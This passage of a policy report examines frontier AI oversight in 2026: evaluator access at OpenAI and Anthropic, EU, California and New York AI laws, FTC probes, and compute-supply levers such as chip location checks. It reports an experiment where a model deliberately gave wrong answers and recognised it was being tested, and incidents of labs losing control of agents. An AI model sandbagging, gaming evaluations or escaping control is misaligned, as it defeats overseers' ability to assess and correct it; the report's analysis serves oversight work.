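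Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators may examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the magazine's criticism.

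The pilots still improve on METR's June test, for which OpenAI had to approve the text. Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But as Mowshowitz noted, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and a regime needs this check more than any other.

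By the start of December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had not yet kept its own. The heads of Google DeepMind and xAI had made no such promise in their September replies. METR had published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting since the October announcement, but it had been writing such reviews for a year, so the new ones are little evidence of what the new access adds.

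### Too few evaluators, and models that notice tests

METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, so qualified people are now probably scarcer than money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's six must both read a lab's internal reports and design their own tests. The Hugging Face investigators faced the same problem with a single incident.

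Some models recognise when they are being tested, a problem that better staffing would not solve. In 2025 Apollo gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a biology test along with evidence that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test* reports that in one version of the experiment, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation 33% of the time. In one run it deliberately wrote several wrong answers, then concluded that this was probably a test of ethics and that it should answer correctly. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, evaluators learn little about how it will behave in real use. This is a strong argument for letting them examine records of real internal use, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

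### Why labs limit access

Labs have some good reasons to be careful. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Thieves also target evaluators. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Outside tests can also cause harm, especially when testers turn off safeguards to measure a model's full ability. In August OpenAI disclosed that models had exceeded the intended limits in tests by two outside partners.

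These dangers justify requiring evaluators to work on the lab's premises and computers, and leaving some details unpublished. They are a much weaker reason to let the lab choose which employees an evaluator may question.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because they are often part of the evidence. To confirm that a lab was keeping to an agreed pace, an evaluator would need to know how much compute it used for training and how quickly its internal models were improving. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly. An evaluator could examine the figures in confidence and publish only whether the lab had kept to the agreed pace. If the labs ever agreed on one, METR's existing access at Anthropic might be enough to do this.

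## What regulators can require and enforce

METR can read Anthropic's internal reports only with Anthropic's permission, which Anthropic could withdraw. A law can make this kind of access compulsory. It also binds a lab's rivals, so a careful lab has less reason to fear being overtaken by one that skips the same precaution. In Gan's model, labs accept far more delay under a common rule than when each decides alone. A law also penalizes breaches and survives a change of management. A lab's board cannot repeal it, whereas Anthropic's board was able to drop the company's pledge to pause in February 2026.

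How much this helps depends on what the law requires. The frontier AI laws of the European Union, California and New York mostly require labs to write safety plans, assess risks, publish some of the results and report accidents. None of them limits how fast a lab may develop its models.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. A penalty therefore deters it only if

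p × F > G,

where p is the chance that a regulator detects the breach, proves it and imposes the penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker put this reasoning in mathematical form in 1968.

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for the maker of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical lab with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. If it could earn an extra €300 million by skipping two months of required safety tests, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought its chance of being fined was above one third. At a 20% chance, its expected fine would be €180 million, which is less than it would gain by skipping the tests. If skipping them would earn it €1 billion, even the certainty of the maximum fine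 would not deter it.

Fast growth weakens the fine further. If the lab's turnover had tripled in a year from €10 billion, the cap would be €300 million, so even if punishment were certain, the fine would at most cancel the gain.

The power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent. If losing European customers would cost the lab another €1.5 billion in profit, the total loss would be €2.4 billion, and a chance of punishment above 12.5% would be enough to deter it. But regulators may hesitate to remove a product that many European businesses rely on, and a lab that expects them to hesitate will assume a lower chance of punishment.

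Fines do not work well against catastrophes, because the company responsible may no longer exist to pay them. The law therefore has to punish labs for failing to take precautions before anyone is hurt, which requires regulators to know what each lab was supposed to do and whether it did it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking,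 harmful manipulation and loss of control among the dangers these providers must address.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it is about as capable as those above it. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has the burden of proof, and the Commission does not have to show that a model is dangerous before the duties apply.

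Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta's refusal to sign matters less than its refusal to join a slowdown, because the EU AI Act binds Meta either way.

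So far the Commission has mainly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. The Commission can also go on to evaluate the model itself.

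In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the Commission asked them four months after the Hugging Face attack.

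The Act is also poorly suited to this kind of incident. It exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. The Commission reads the safety duties as covering the whole life of a model that is later sold, but it is unclear how far those duties apply to an experimental model that a lab runs internally and never sells.

Politics may also make the Commission cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, and one of them told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By the start of December, four months had passed without a publicly reported fine or restriction under the general-purpose model rules. A fair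 investigation takes longer than that, so it is too early to call the law ineffective, but labs have little reason yet to raise their estimates of p.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law written for frontier labs. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

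The duty to follow the framework gives a lab's own promises legal force. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on this duty when it argued that OpenAI might have broken the law with its Astra releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control and had not done so. But each lab writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause as long as it explained why.

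SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. As signed in 2025, the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had to report it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

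California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, bringing both of his claims under older, more general laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

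California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. OpenAI could be hurt more by the state's demands that it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and that a court order it to change how it tests models.

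Two other California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. In their 2025 forms, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify that AI systems meet safety standards, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency. Both address a gap in the White House Accord, which does not specify who is qualified to be an auditor.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 in most respects, but it gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the labs. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

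| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers that put such models on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Requests to more than 30 companies |
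| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models presumed (above 10²⁵ FLOP) or designated to carry systemic risk | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The same, and the Commission can restrict the model | The same | Requests on safety in August; more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report risks and incidents | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | The state's suit against OpenAI brings its claims under other laws |
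| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. The state penalties can therefore deter only violations that bring small gains, unless a lab also fears the publicity or lawsuits that might follow.

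### China's rules

China controls the release of AI services more directly than the United States does, but mainly for reasons other than frontier safety. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the government can keep a model off the market, a power no American regulator clearly has. Most of the tests concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms.

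The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, government-backed guidance that China revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons but carries no penalties. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. China therefore has much of the regulatory apparatus for a frontier safety law, but it has not clearly applied it to the dangers that worry Amodei and Hassabis.

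### The dispute in Washington

Congress had passed no binding law on frontier safety by the start of December 2026. For more than a year, much of the argument in Washington was about whether to stop states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

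A president cannot override state law without Congress, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any court had decided the cases. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

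In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, administration officials also discussed requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to government drug approval. The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September contains no such requirement.

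The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The wider package from which it came would also block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. A weak federal law could therefore leave the labs with fewer duties than they have now.

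The midterm elections in November changed who will write the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined the two, so some voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents. Still, it suggests that ignoring the issue is now politically riskier than September's polling implied.

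Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when labs use AI to build its successors. It would be closer to what Amodei wants, although audits wouldn't limit how fast labs develop AI.

Even so, the new majorities cannot easily pass a law that Trump opposes. They would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and the head of EPIC both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, and an industry representative questioned how comprehensive any bill would be.

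The states may move first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue under existing consumer law, as Bonta has done, without waiting for a frontier AI statute.

### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

The Federal Trade Commission has no special authority over AI safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important to their decisions. A lab that advertises safety tests it doesn't carry out could fall under this rule.

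The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over possible harm to consumers. Two weeks later it sent those two companies civil subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, it asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case because investigators can use them to compare what a lab told the public with what it did. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

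This power has two weaknesses as a deterrent. The FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop after a first deception, with heavy fines if the company breaks that order. The rule also puts labs that make definite promises at greater legal risk than labs that promise nothing. It is much easier to prove that a lab broke a commitment to pause than that it fell short of a "public goal", the phrase Anthropic now uses for its safety roadmap. If the FTC enforced promises strictly and no law required labs to make any, cautious lawyers would advise labs to promise less. California's requirement to publish a framework partly solves this, because a lab that publishes nothing also breaks the law.

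### Compute, capability or company

For every frontier AI law, lawmakers have to decide whom it covers, based on the compute used in training, what a model can do, or the company that makes it.

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a lab can calculate a model's total training compute before training starts, and the data centre's owner can often check the figure roughly. The rule therefore applies before a dangerous model exists. A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would be above the EU's threshold and below California's. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs may be more capable than its own training compute suggests, and any fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

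A capability threshold targets the danger itself. If the worry is models that can break into well-defended computer systems, it makes sense to regulate those models, however much compute they used. But someone, usually the lab, has to test the model first, and some models can tell when they are being tested. The results also have to be interpreted, which took OpenAI weeks for Astra. A lab also has a reason not to test thoroughly if finding a danger would bring burdensome duties.

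Rules that apply to a whole company have become more attractive since the Hugging Face attack, where the failures were OpenAI's weak test environment and poor monitoring. These are faults in how a company works, and they affect even models it never sells. Regulators can easily verify revenue from audited accounts, and a high revenue threshold spares universities and small firms. But it would miss a well-funded newcomer that trains a frontier model before it has many customers.

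Most lawmakers combine these approaches. SB 53 uses compute and revenue together. Saxena describes the FRONTIER Act as setting duties by what a system can do, while Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes tiers based on the developer's size. A sensible law would use AI development spending or revenue to decide which companies regulators watch, compute to give early notice of large training runs, and capability to decide which safeguards a model needs. SB 53's approach is weaker because most of its duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so a lab can escape them by staying below either one.

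### Capture and dependence on the labs

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for jobs in the industry, rely on its experts, or fear the economic damage if companies leave.

California has good reason for that last fear. Its AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued OpenAI anyway, which is fairly strong evidence against simple regulatory capture. The federal evidence is more mixed. Ferguson's FTC is investigating the labs, but Ferguson also sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI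 than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Private lawsuits offer a partial defence against regulatory capture, because a captured official cannot stop them. On 12 November four non-profits sued five frontier companies under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). But private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when their main concern is a disaster that has not happened.

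Regulators' lack of knowledge is probably a more immediate problem than capture. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint, which says the company replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and has published detailed reports. Whoever is right, the state had legal power to demand documents but went to court without answers to its detailed questions, and it knew less about the attack than three invited investigators had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

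OpenAI also gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and the state then used this admission against it. That may be fair to the public, but other labs will notice that OpenAI became a defendant after counting and reporting its failures. A reporting law works better if the penalty for hiding an incident is much higher than the penalty for having one. SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation is too low to create that gap for a large lab.

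Legally required audits could give regulators more information, but the panel on 1 December raised practical doubts. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. Both are right. Having the regulator choose the auditors and bill the labs would at least address Fiefia's worry.

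The EU has the same difficulty. An open letter to its leaders, which Uuk summarises, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. It asked the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about things such as test results and compute use. Claims about compute are probably the easiest to check, because labs often buy their chips and rent much of their computing power from other companies, which keep their own records.

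## What compute suppliers control and what they want

The companies that sell chips and rent out computing power could support a safety regime by restricting a lab's supply as well as by confirming its figures. A chip designer can refuse an order, and a cloud company can shut off a customer's access within minutes. How much this achieves depends on whether the lab can get computing power elsewhere.

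### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chipmakers use light to print an AI chip's circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that can print with it. TSMC uses these machines to make logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. According to the research group Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre dies that leading AI chips need.

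A die also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory in quantity. SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by SamMobile (2026). TSMC then sets the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* calls this packaging step a critical chokepoint because conventional packaging cannot connect the parts densely enough.

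Rationing memory and packaging would be a better way to limit AI than rationing dies. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both by value, but only about 12% of advanced dies. Rationing dies would therefore also affect phones and laptops, while rationing packaging would affect almost nothing except AI.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon chips provided much of the rest. AMD is a smaller American competitor. Huawei sells mainly in China, where it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute, at least on paper.

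Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad. These figures are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts most of its uncertainty ranges at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Errors of that size could change the order of close competitors, but Google would still have more compute than all Chinese companies together.

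Some labs depend on these owners far more than others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and they rented nearly all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has enough data centres to rent some capacity to Anthropic and Google.

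### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. They named four useful properties of compute:

- It is detectable, because large data centres need a lot of land, cooling and electricity. OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.
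- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip. Nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is public.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a rule need bind only a few companies.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this concentration with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of these goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

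By this count, AI hardware has fewer sellers than nuclear equipment, which should make it easier to control. But chips have far more legitimate buyers than uranium centrifuges do, and the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or to run a film recommendation system. Belfield also assumed that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute in a few places, and acknowledged that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case for controlling hardware.

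### The levers

The higher a supplier is in the chain, the harder it is for a lab to avoid it, but the less the supplier knows about the lab. ASML could eventually deprive every lab of new chips by withholding its machines, but it has no way to aim this at a reckless lab and spare a careful one. A cloud company can stop a single customer today, though the customer may move to a competitor. Most of the levers between these extremes would need an order from a government:

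| Lever | Who could order it | What the supplier can see | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or ranking buyers | A government, through licences, or the seller | The buyer and the delivery address, but often not a later resale | In use for trade controls and business reasons |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | A government, or a chip seller as a condition of sale | The customer's stated identity, its payments, and the chips it rents | In use, mainly to keep out restricted Chinese companies |
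| Reports of large training runs | A government | Number of chips, hours, and data traffic, but usually not the model | The main US requirement ended in January 2025 |
| Cutting off service | A court, a regulator, or the cloud company under its contract | The same records, plus complaints from outside | In use for breaches of contract |
| Location checks | A government or a chip designer | Which chip is where, but not who is using it | Nvidia is making its software compulsory for some foreign clouds |
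| Usage checks on chips | A government, or states under a treaty | Whether a chip is busy with undeclared work | Proposed only |

There is no publicly known case of a supplier using any of these levers against a frontier lab because its models were unsafe.

Belfield's version of the first lever would make access to chips conditional on compliance. A regulator would approve labs that accept oversight, and sellers would check for that approval before letting anyone build up a large stock of advanced chips. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, cloud companies would have to apply the same condition to their customers. Without an order from a regulator, a supplier can still choose whom to serve first when chips are scarce. It could favour careful labs, but it would then turn away paying customers.

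Identity checks come from banking, where a bank must find out who really controls an account. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what large customers are doing, and enforce the rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train a frontier model and be able to shut down their work.

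The checks now in use are meant to enforce export controls. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. Nvidia has since asked cloud companies for assurances that they will not install its chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. An honest assurance can still be wrong if a cloud company's customer is secretly acting for a restricted company.

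A report of a large training run would rely on a simple calculation. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The total is

50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is above California's threshold. But the same rental could also serve a popular chatbot. The cloud company can look at traffic for clues, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data with one another. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it would for customers. A lab could also split the work evenly between two cloud companies, each of which would see only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator would have to combine their reports to notice.

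President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and owners to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU and California place their duties on the model's developer, so a regulator that wants to check the developer's compute figure has to ask the cloud company separately.

Cutting off service is the fastest way for a compute supplier to act against a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store mass surveillance data. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. The case shows that a cloud company will sometimes act against an important customer, but may rely on press reports to learn what the customer is doing.

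Suppliers' control over compute also affects labs unevenly. It could stop OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent compute and have both promised to admit outside evaluators, but not Google or Meta, which own their data centres. A rule that relied on this control alone would most restrict the labs that rent, and could push them to build their own data centres.

### Checks on the chips themselves

A chip can help prove where it is. In one design, a trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go both ways. If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested.

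Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a small program that runs on the customer's server. It collects data about the chips, but cannot change anything, and sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It has no satellite positioning or remote off switch.

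Nvidia originally described this software as "opt-in". On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it so that US officials could check where the chips were. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Even if each of those chips has the computing power of two or three H100s, together they provide only about 2% of the total Nvidia compute implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Nvidia has also not said when the requirement starts or which chips it covers, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

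For a safety regime, knowing what a chip is doing would be more useful than knowing where it is. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody declared. The auditor learns only that the chip is busy, which protects trade secrets, but would still need to visit or ask for records to find out why.

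Nvidia has opposed stronger built-in controls. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This is a serious objection to an off switch, since whoever stole the key could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as in labs, but a much weaker one to a location check, which cannot turn anything off. Reber did not object to software that the owner chooses to install.

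Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold there. Chinese customers who suspect that Washington can track or disable Nvidia's chips are more likely to buy from Huawei.

### Why suppliers gain from a race

Suppliers earn more when labs expand faster. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its spending had stayed at the 2025 level, its suppliers would have sold about $33 billion less. A slowdown in research alone would hurt them less. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and a lab that slows its research can use the spare chips to serve more customers. A supplier could therefore tolerate a modest pace limit, but it has little reason to ask for one.

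Many suppliers have also invested in their customers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's 2025 restructuring, and Google and Amazon have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire about a tenth of AMD's shares as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips. A supplier that cut off one of these labs would lose the sales and part of its investment.

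Compute suppliers may also be able to use financing to influence safety. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was taking "a strong look" at which kinds of companies it would help finance. The remark raised concern about Nvidia's role as the industry's central bank, according to Hindustan Times. A company with that role could make its financing conditional on safety. Nvidia has not proposed this, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees little need for a slowdown.

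Nvidia's largest customers have some power over it. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Several also design their own chips. Google gets about three quarters of its compute from its own processors, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If Nvidia alone imposed safety conditions, these customers could move more of their work to other chips. They would find it much harder to avoid conditions imposed by TSMC or the memory makers, because those companies also supply Nvidia's competitors.

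Google would have a different problem, because Anthropic is both its customer and its competitor. If Google refused to serve Anthropic for safety reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting the public or its own models, and Anthropic would have grounds for an antitrust complaint.

### How the White House got Huang back

Governments can quickly override some of these interests. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess H20 inventory and purchase obligations.

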